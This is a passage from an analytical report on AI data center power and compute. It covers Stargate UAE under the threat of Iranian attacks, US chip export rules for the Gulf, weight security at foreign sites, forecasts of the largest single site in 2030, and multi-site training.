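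The December date is plausible but poorly documented. Epoch AI's latest satellite image was a year old and showed two partly built data centers. Epoch estimated their opening date partly by comparing them with a similar building in Ajman, another emirate, which was more than a year late.

The January 2028 date looks optimistic. It requires eight more 100 MW buildings, and the image showed no clear sign of them. If each takes a year and a half, as Epoch AI assumes for the first two, all eight had to be under construction by about July 2026. Epoch AI also doesn't mention the war when explaining the date, although the builders now have to protect the site against air attack.

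### Iranian attacks and the revised plan

The United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In March, its attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Reuters reported that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in an April video that included a map purportedly showing the site. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. In October, a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guard warned that AI facilities across the region could become targets if fighting resumed.

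At full size, Stargate UAE would lose about 2.2e28 FLOP in a six-month outage, nearly as much as two of the 100-day runs in the table. An attacker could also stop the site without hitting the computers, by destroying a substation or the cooling equipment.

Emirati officials have responded by reconsidering the single campus. Four of Reuters' sources said in September that the project would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were also considering air defenses, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, facilities inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviewed the details. Construction of the first phase was to continue, with some changes to protect it.

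Dispersal makes sense for national security, but the UAE would lose its claim to one of the world's largest single sites. If the remaining 4 GW went to four or more separate locations, the largest site might stay at about 1 GW. Each location would also need its own grid connection, cooling and backup power. The UAE is small enough that fast network links between sites are realistic, so one company could still try to train a model across them.

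### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has a much larger grid than the UAE, but the largest sites in its published plans are smaller. Humain, the state-owned AI company, announced in 2025 that it aimed for 1.9 GW of data centers by 2030 and about 6 GW by 2034. These are totals for many sites. Its largest announced project for a single AI developer was a 500 MW data center for xAI, now SpaceXAI. Another company, DataVolt, planned a 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea, with its first phase due in 2028.

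None of these appeared in Epoch AI's June 2026 list of large AI sites. The list is far from complete, but a site close in size to the largest American ones would be hard to miss.

Chips are a tighter limit than power for now. In November 2025, the American government authorized Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, which would use less than 100 MW. A 1.5 GW campus would need many more approvals of that size. Saudi Arabia also faces much of the same risk of attack as the UAE.

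### Malaysia, India, Europe, Canada and China

The table lists a large site in each of the other candidate countries. The power figures for the Malaysian site assume chips as efficient as Abilene's. The power range for Zhangbei covers chip efficiencies from that of H100s to that of the Huawei chips at Horinger. The plans for India, Norway, France and Canada date from 2024 or 2025 and may have changed.

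| Site | Capacity in 2026 | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | About 230 MW in April | About 400 MW by October 2026 |
| Reliance's Jamnagar campus, India | Not on Epoch AI's June list | Up to 3 GW |
| Narvik, Norway | Not on Epoch AI's June list | 230 MW, with another 290 MW possible |
| Fouju, France | Not on Epoch AI's June list | 1.4 GW |
| Wonder Valley, Canada | Not on Epoch AI's June list | 7.5 GW |
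| Alibaba Zhangbei, China | About 180–270 MW | No expansion listed |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 170 MW | 351 MW in early 2028 |

The largest plans have the least firm backing. Wonder Valley, in Alberta, would be larger than any American campus under construction, but its developer announced it without naming a company that would use the computers. Epoch AI's estimates cover only the Malaysian site and the two Chinese ones. The Malaysian site is the largest of the three, and its projected size is less than half of Abilene's. The only European site on the June list, at Sines in Portugal, had 32,000 H100-equivalents in April and was to reach 470,000 in September 2027.

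China has the strongest case on power alone, but it can't get enough advanced chips. Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with 1,210 at Abilene. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger's computing capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's. One report suggests the campus could eventually have up to 50 buildings, but nobody has confirmed that expansion.

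Huawei's shortage is partly one of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that an AI chip needs beside its processor. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and Epoch AI expects the gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028. Over the same period, however, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from almost 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two 2028 ratios puts Huawei's output of computing power at about 1% of Nvidia's.

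American policy could change this quickly. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 could let the country build some of the world's largest AI data centers. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so three million would have nearly three times the computing capacity Colossus 2 reached in June. At 1.4 kW each, they would need about 4.2 GW, which China could supply far more easily than the UAE.

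### The conditions on American chips

Companies still generally need an American license to send advanced AI chips to the UAE, but a rule published on July 14, 2026, exempts approved buyers. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists them as Emirati government agencies, eight American companies (including OpenAI, Oracle, Microsoft and xAI) and their subsidiaries, and G42 and its subsidiary Core42. The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every user of the chips are on the approved list.

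G42 and Core42 have only a temporary 270-day approval, which expires on April 6, 2027, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder*. To remain approved after that, they must become "U.S. companies" or apply for a new approval, which the Commerce Department would judge partly on their compliance record and American security interests.

That date falls before most of Stargate UAE's chips are due. Epoch AI projects that by January 2028 the site will have 1.77 million H100-equivalents beyond the first 200 MW, which would take about 200,000 Rubin chips at Nvidia's specified speed. Earlier export agreements reportedly allowed G42 or Oracle to buy 100,000 leading Nvidia chips a year. If that limit returned, the 200,000 chips would take two years to arrive.

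G42 might avoid the problem by letting Oracle own the chips, since Oracle and OpenAI both have approval with no listed expiry date. But a future American administration could change the rule for everyone. A developer who builds in the UAE therefore depends on the Emirati government for power and the American government for chips.

France, Norway and Canada are not subject to this licensing requirement, which makes them safer choices for chip supply. But none of them has shown that it can bring several gigawatts to one site by 2030.

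### Protecting the model

Training a model abroad also exposes its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying for its training. A ten-trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up 10 terabytes, which would fit on a few ordinary drives.

Large sites are hard to secure anywhere. Gigawatt-scale construction can involve thousands of workers from many organizations, and Epoch AI notes that vetting all of them is difficult. At a foreign campus, the host government also has legal power over the site, its staff and its electricity. In the UAE, the national security adviser also controls the company that leads the project.

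Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cyber security, said in November that protection has to cover substations, cables and every supplier with remote access, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). These measures could keep out ordinary thieves and foreign spies, but they do much less to protect a developer from the host.

Keeping training in the United States would only partly remove the risk of stolen weights. A data center that serves customers also needs a copy of the weights, so a developer that runs its best model in Abu Dhabi takes some of the same risk even if it trained the model in Texas. A training site abroad adds the risk that someone steals a model before its release or tampers with it.

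### Should the largest runs go abroad?

Zanon's main argument for the UAE is speed. State-backed companies there plan the power plants, the transmission lines and much of the demand together, while an American developer can wait years behind other projects. This is sensible, but the results so far don't support it very well. If the first 200 MW opened on December 1, it took about 18 months from land clearing, slightly longer than the first buildings at Abilene and New Carlisle and more than twice as long as Colossus 2. Coordinated planning could help more with a second or third gigawatt, when new power plants matter most.

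The American government's case for exporting chips to the UAE is mainly about the alliance. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's status as a major defense partner and its support during the strikes on Iran. Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026) reports that the government also cited trade and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. These are much stronger reasons to sell the UAE chips than to put the most valuable training runs there.

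Senator Elizabeth Warren criticized the rule and wanted the commerce secretary to testify about its possible national security risks, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The rule also promises favorable review of license applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investor. MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency from a company linked to President Trump's family, which gives opponents another reason to question how the government made its decision.

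Daniel Benaim, a former State Department official, takes a middle position. He called the war an "economic earthquake" for Gulf states that had marketed themselves as safe havens, and said protecting their infrastructure was vital. Protection makes Gulf sites more usable but raises their cost and may delay them.

The arguments against training abroad are more convincing as long as American sites have comparable power. OpenAI can use a foreign site to serve customers instead, and losing one data center matters less for that because others can take over some of the work. This seems to be at least part of the plan in Abu Dhabi. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said Stargate UAE would have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. The case for training abroad would be stronger if American developers couldn't get more than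 2 or 3 GW at one site in the United States and a foreign host could provide it.

### Could a foreign site be the largest by 2030?

No foreign site is on course to exceed the largest American one by 2030. Stargate UAE has the firmest plan for 1 GW abroad, but Fairwater Wisconsin is planned to have 2.26 GW in 2028. Stargate UAE would also have only a little over half as much computing capacity in January 2028 as the 3.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI projects for Meta's Hyperion. Epoch AI projects 4.2 million for the Shackelford campus in Texas by the end of that year.

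The Abu Dhabi campus could in principle still catch up. If it reached 1 GW of IT power in January 2028 and then added 0.7 GW a year, about the recent pace of the leading American campuses, it would have about 3 GW at the end of 2030. Hyperion could have about as much if three of its next seven gas units open in 2030. But Entergy has a site and specific power plants for those units, while the UAE would need to reverse its move towards smaller sites, commit new generation to this one and secure a supply of chips well beyond April 2027.

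China could overtake the UAE as the main foreign candidate if the United States allowed large chip exports. China could supply the electricity and could probably build a multi-gigawatt campus by 2030. Under the current chip shortage, Horinger's projected 351 MW in 2028 is a better indication of the scale to expect.

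## Forecasts of the largest site in 2030

Published forecasts for 2030 range from 1 GW for one campus to 16 GW for one training run. Much of the difference arises because the forecasts measure different things. The highest figures are estimates of how much power AI developers will want, whether or not it can be supplied. The largest site under construction in November 2026 is due to reach only about 2.3 GW of IT power, in 2028. An expansion awaiting approval could raise the largest site to about 3 GW by the end of 2030.

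### What the forecasts measure

Most of the high forecasts are based on how much electricity training would need as it grows. According to TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*, RAND, an American research institute, estimated that one site might need as much as 1 GW for training in 2028 and 8 GW in 2030 if training compute kept growing at its recent rate.

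*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI systems had doubled every nine months. Each year companies used 1.6 times as many chips, and each chip was 1.6 times as fast. If these trends continued, the leading system in June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 GW of power, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Epoch AI thought companies could probably get the chips and the money, but might not get the power.

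IFP, an American think tank, started from companies' plans. It expected the largest clusters to have close to a million chips and use around 5 GW by 2030, if enough power was available.

| Forecaster | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| EPRI and Epoch AI, 2025 | 4–16 GW by 2030 | Power wanted by the largest training run |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | 9 GW in June 2030 | Power wanted by the leading system |
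| RAND | Up to 8 GW by 2030 | Power wanted for training at one location |
| IFP | About 5 GW by 2030 | Companies' plans, if they can get the power |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 1–5 GW by 2030 | Power that one campus could probably get |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | 2.3 GW of IT power in 2028 | Largest site under construction |

These figures don't necessarily contradict each other. Developers may well want 9 GW in one place and get only 3 GW.

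### The EPRI and Epoch AI model

The most detailed of these forecasts is the one that Epoch AI prepared for EPRI in August 2025. It rests on a simple relationship:

growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in efficiency)

A longer run spreads the same computation over more days, so it needs fewer chips at once. More efficient chips need less power for the same work. In the paper's example, compute grows fourfold a year, run length by 26% and efficiency by 40%, so power grows each year by a factor of 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3. That is close to the growth of 2.2 times a year measured for frontier runs since 2018.

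For the years to 2030, they used these ranges:

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2 times (3.6 to 4.9) |
| Chip efficiency | 33% to 52% |
| Run length | 10% to 20% |

A computer simulation then drew a random value for each of the three inputs, combined them, and repeated this many times. The median result was 2.6 times a year, and 80% of the results fell between 2.2 and 2.9. Combining the most extreme inputs would give a range of 2.0 to 3.3, but the simulation rarely drew three extreme values that pushed the result in the same direction.

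The starting point matters as much as the growth rate. The researchers fitted a trend line to the largest training runs, and it stood at about 80 MW at the beginning of 2025. Five years of growth turns that into:

- 80 MW × 2.2⁵ = 4.1 GW
- 80 MW × 2.6⁵ = 9.5 GW
- 80 MW × 2.9⁵ = 16.4 GW

The published range of 4 to 16 GW seems to describe the beginning of 2030. The largest training run in early 2025, for Grok 3, had a peak capacity of 150 MW, nearly twice the trend line's value. Starting the projection from that run instead of the trend line would almost double every result.

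The forecast is higher than the historical trend mostly because the researchers expected run lengths to grow more slowly. If developers can't keep making their runs longer, they need more chips at once to sustain the same growth in compute. Developers could instead let compute grow more slowly, as EPRI acknowledges, so the paper offers the historical rate of 2.2 times a year as a more conservative forecast. An appendix gives an even lower rate, 1.95 times a year, for the measured power capacity of the leading AI supercomputers.

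Cost could also slow the growth. EPRI estimates that xAI's Memphis cluster cost about $7 billion and warns that a single cluster could cost hundreds of billions by 2030 if growth continues. It considers a slowdown almost certain by the 2030s.

The forecast's main limitation for this question is that it does not model in detail the limits on supplying this much power. Epoch AI acknowledges this in its summary and adds that such growth may not be feasible by 2030, especially at the upper end. The paper describes the feasibility of a 10 GW run as uncertain, even across several sites. Its range of 4 to 16 GW is best read as an estimate of demand from one training run, which could be spread over more than one site.

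### Where the 1 to 5 GW range came from

Epoch AI's 2024 range for a single campus estimated how much power could be supplied, but it was based on thin evidence. The lower figure came from Amazon's contract for 960 MW of nuclear power in Pennsylvania. The upper figure came from reports that OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and Microsoft were pursuing 5 GW campuses.

The lower end is already out of date, since New Carlisle probably passed 1 GW of IT power in October 2026. The upper end was based on a 5 GW campus that OpenAI and Microsoft had discussed, which EPRI listed as "possibly canceled" by August 2025. Meta's later proposal for 5 GW at Hyperion supports the upper end better because it has a site and specific power plants, although the last of those plants are not due until 2031.

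Epoch AI's 2026 forecasts stop in 2028. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the known sites that could plausibly set a record and concluded that the largest site's computing capacity was unlikely to grow faster than its recent rate of 3.3 times a year (Epoch AI). In September, it made a similar comparison for power, and the result was less encouraging.

### What the trend implies for 2030

The simplest forecast takes the largest site of November 2026 and applies the growth rate of 2.2 times a year:

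1.037 GW × 2.2⁴ = 24 GW in November 2030

The remaining weeks of the year would bring the total to about 27 GW, so a round figure is 25 GW of IT power.

This is higher than EPRI's whole 4 to 16 GW range, even though it uses the growth rate that gives the bottom of that range. One reason is that it covers almost another year of growth. The other is that it starts from a higher level. At 2.2 times a year, the paper's trend line would have reached only about 340 MW in November 2026, while New Carlisle had three times as much. A site can have much more power than a training run uses because companies also use sites to serve customers and do research.

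The growth rate is also uncertain. In September, Epoch AI estimated that the power record had grown 2.3 times a year since mid-2024, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.9 to 2.7. Growth looks faster, at 2.6 times a year, when measured from Colossus 1's 139 MW. But Epoch AI starts with Google's Papillion site, which already had 237 MW in August 2024. Colossus 1 had the most computing capacity in September 2024, but not the most power.

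Over four years, small differences in the growth rate lead to very different forecasts. Growth of 1.9 times a year would give 15 GW at the end of 2030, and 2.7 times a year would give 64 GW. The estimate also relies on only six records, two of which New Carlisle set by expanding when it was already the largest site. When Epoch AI varied the dates and capacities to reflect measurement error, growth rates ranged from 1.5 to 2.9 times a year.

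A 25 GW site is hard to reconcile with other evidence:

- **Construction:** The site would have to add almost 6 GW a year, about eight times as much as any of the three leading campuses added in the year to November 2026.
- **Electricity:** With a PUE of 1.2, it would need 30 GW of facility power, about a third of Texas's record demand.
- **Cost:** At $30 billion per gigawatt, the computing hardware would cost $750 billion.
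- **Share of the industry:** EPRI expected all American AI data centers to need a little over 50 GW by 2030, so one site would account for more than half of the total. In mid-2025, New Carlisle had less than a tenth.

The trend has to slow because a single site can't grow faster than the whole industry indefinitely. In most of the projections that EPRI reviewed, total AI capacity grows 40–70% a year, while the capacity of the largest site has been more than doubling each year. Total capacity could turn out higher than the paper expected, but a 25 GW site would still need an extraordinary share of it.

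### Why the tracked sites reach only 2.3 GW

The largest site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, is projected to reach 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. The trend gives 27 GW at the end of 2030, 12 times as much. Most of this gap comes from the difference in dates, because growth of 2.2 times a year multiplies capacity by eight between May 2028 and the end of 2030. For May 2028, the trend would give 3.4 GW, about one and a half times Fairwater's projected capacity.

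Epoch AI finds a larger shortfall because it uses a slightly higher growth rate and a fitted line that runs above the latest records. New Carlisle's October expansion and Colossus 2's next expansion, expected in February 2027, are consistent with that line. But the three records projected for 2028, at Hyperion, New Carlisle and Fairwater Wisconsin, would have about half the power the line predicts.

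Part of the shortfall may arise because Epoch AI lists a planned site only after construction starts, which leaves out campuses that break ground in 2027 or later. This omission matters much more for 2030 than for early 2028.

But delays and smaller plans reduce the expected power of the largest site. Good Judgment Open's *As of 18 December 2026, how powerful will the largest announced frontier* (2025) asked forecasters to predict the power of the largest American site that Epoch AI would list a year later, counting plans up to 2030. Fairwater Wisconsin was the largest at the time, at 3,328 MW, and five of the six possible answers were for 3,000 MW or more. By the November 2026 estimates, Fairwater would have about 2,700 MW of facility power, so the correct answer would be "Less than 3,000 MW".

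Two rough extrapolations from Fairwater's 2.26 GW in May 2028 put the largest site at 4.1 GW or 6.6 GW at the end of 2030. The lower figure assumes the largest site keeps adding 0.7 GW a year, about the recent pace of the leading campuses. The higher figure assumes growth of 1.5 times a year, the rate Epoch AI found when it fitted projected records separately from past ones. Epoch AI calls the projected records weak evidence of a slowdown, so they are even weaker evidence of what will happen after 2028.

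### Three cases for the end of 2030

Counting only sites under construction, the largest in 2030 would be Fairwater Wisconsin, with a planned 2.3 GW of IT power. To finish it by the 2028 target date, Microsoft would have to build several times faster than it has so far. Finishing by the end of 2030 would require adding about 460 MW a year, compared with the 369 MW Microsoft added in the latest year. The main risk is that Microsoft reduces the plan again.

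Counting only the expansions with approved plants or signed power contracts barely changes the forecast. The contracts for OpenAI's Georgia campus and Microsoft's campus in Reeves County, Texas, would each support about 2.2–2.3 GW of computing, and Georgia Power won't finish its deliveries until 2032. These contracts raise the chance of a site above 2 GW, but not of a much larger one.

Hyperion could have more power if Louisiana's commission approves its seven additional gas units. This case assumes that the commission approves them and, less certainly, that three are running by the end of 2030. The campus would then have power for about 3 GW of computing.

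If the largest site keeps growing 2.2 times a year, it would reach about 25 GW in 2030. No developer has arranged anything close to this much power at one site.

The table converts each case to FLOP, assuming Rubin chips, 8-bit arithmetic, 35% utilization and the whole site working on one run. Each gigawatt of IT power then gives 2.1e28 FLOP in 100 days. The table also includes a 200-day run, since runs could be that long by 2030.

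| Case | IT power at the end of 2030 | 100-day run | 200-day run | Assumption that carries the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites under construction only | 2.3 GW | 4.8e28 FLOP | 9.6e28 FLOP | Microsoft completes Fairwater Wisconsin at its planned size |
| Expansions with secured power | 3 GW | 6.4e28 FLOP | 1.3e29 FLOP | Louisiana approves Hyperion's gas units and three are running in time |
| Continued trend | 25 GW | 5.3e29 FLOP | 1.1e30 FLOP | A developer finds more than 20 GW of new power for one site |

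A run that needed the full capacity available at the end of 2030 would finish in 2031. The FLOP figures would be about a third lower if the site's chips were, on average, only as efficient as those Epoch AI projects for Hyperion in January 2028. That could easily be the case at a site that installs its chips gradually between 2026 and 2030.

The 2e29 FLOP run that Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030 would take about 315 days at the 3 GW site. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* reports Epoch AI's estimate that such a run needs 20 million H100-equivalents. A little over half of that could be provided by 3 GW of Rubin chips. Finishing the run in 100 days would require more than 9 GW of IT power.

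The 2.3 GW case is the best supported, since several sites could reach roughly that size. Reaching 3 GW is plausible but depends heavily on one campus. A site of 4 to 7 GW would probably require much faster construction at Hyperion or a new campus with its own power generation. The 25 GW case is useful mainly for showing how much growth would have to slow from its recent trend to match the lower forecasts.

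### Could one run use several campuses?

A developer that can't get 10 GW at one site could train across several. The usual method is data parallelism, in which each campus trains a full copy of the model on different data, and the campuses regularly combine their updates so that the copies match.

Google has already split training across sites on a smaller scale. EPRI reports that Google DeepMind trained Gemini 1.5 across data centers in more than one metropolitan area, using groups of 4,096 chips, although the distance between the data centers is not public. Google has also reportedly built training clusters that span 15 to 50 miles. Other groups have trained models on computers around the world, but at a much smaller scale than a frontier run. In June 2026, Epoch AI still described clusters spanning several campuses as uncommon and demonstrated only below the frontier scale.

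Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a much larger network, in which a 10 GW training run would use the spare capacity of 23 existing gas plants. The data centers would be near the plants, connected by a 4,800 km fiber-optic network. Epoch AI concluded that the run was technically feasible and that, contrary to conventional belief, large pretraining runs do not need one large site. This is a design study, so it is much weaker evidence than a working cluster.

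Signal delay is a fairly small obstacle to splitting a training run between distant sites. Light travels through fiber at about 200,000 km a second, so a signal takes 0.4 milliseconds to cover 80 km and 24 milliseconds to cover 4,800 km. A training step lasts one to ten seconds, which leaves time for several exchanges even over the longer distance.

Moving enough data is harder. Updates for a ten-trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, total 20 terabytes and would take 1.6 seconds to send at 100 terabits a second. If the chips had to wait that long after every ten-second step, the run would lose about 14% of its time. At 4 petabits a second, the low end of the range that Epoch AI considered in 2024, the transfer would take 0.04 seconds. Developers can also send updates while the chips are computing, or send them less often.

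Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a distributed American network could use 2 to 45 GW, enough for 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP. According to EPRI, Anthropic predicted in 2025 that frontier runs would need networked clusters drawing 5 GW by 2027, but gave no concrete plan for building one.

OpenAI's sites show how much difference training across several sites could make. Abilene, Shackelford, New Mexico and Fairwater Wisconsin would have about 6.2 GW of IT power in total if their developers complete them as planned. With Rubin chips throughout, a 100-day run across all four could reach 1.3e29 FLOP, nearly three times what Fairwater Wisconsin could do alone. That is an upper limit, because Microsoft also uses Fairwater, the New Mexico site has no power yet and Abilene has older chips. The four sites are also spread over far more than 50 miles. Abilene and Shackelford are much closer together and would have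 a combined 2.2 GW, about the same as Fairwater Wisconsin.

### When the single-site figure still matters

Splitting a training run between two sites helps only if the second is far enough away to avoid whatever limits the first. A campus 15 miles away can use a different substation, but it may depend on the same regional lines. A campus 50 miles away might be in another utility's territory. Neither location would avoid a shortage of power plants across the PJM grid.

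The capacity of each site also determines how many sites a developer needs. A 10 GW run would take four sites of 3 GW each, or 23 sites averaging 435 MW. More sites mean more permits, more fiber and more places where a failure can interrupt the run. Getting enough power at one campus would avoid most of this work, which probably explains why companies keep planning multi-gigawatt sites. EPRI suggests that they may simply not have run out of places with good grid connections yet.

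The power available at a single site firmly limits training for a developer that has only one very large campus, or whose campuses lack fast enough links. It is a much looser limit for Google, which has already trained across several sites, and for runs that consist largely of reinforcement learning. Single-site forecasts matter to utilities in either case, because a 3 GW campus needs the same substations and power plants whether it trains a model alone or with three others.
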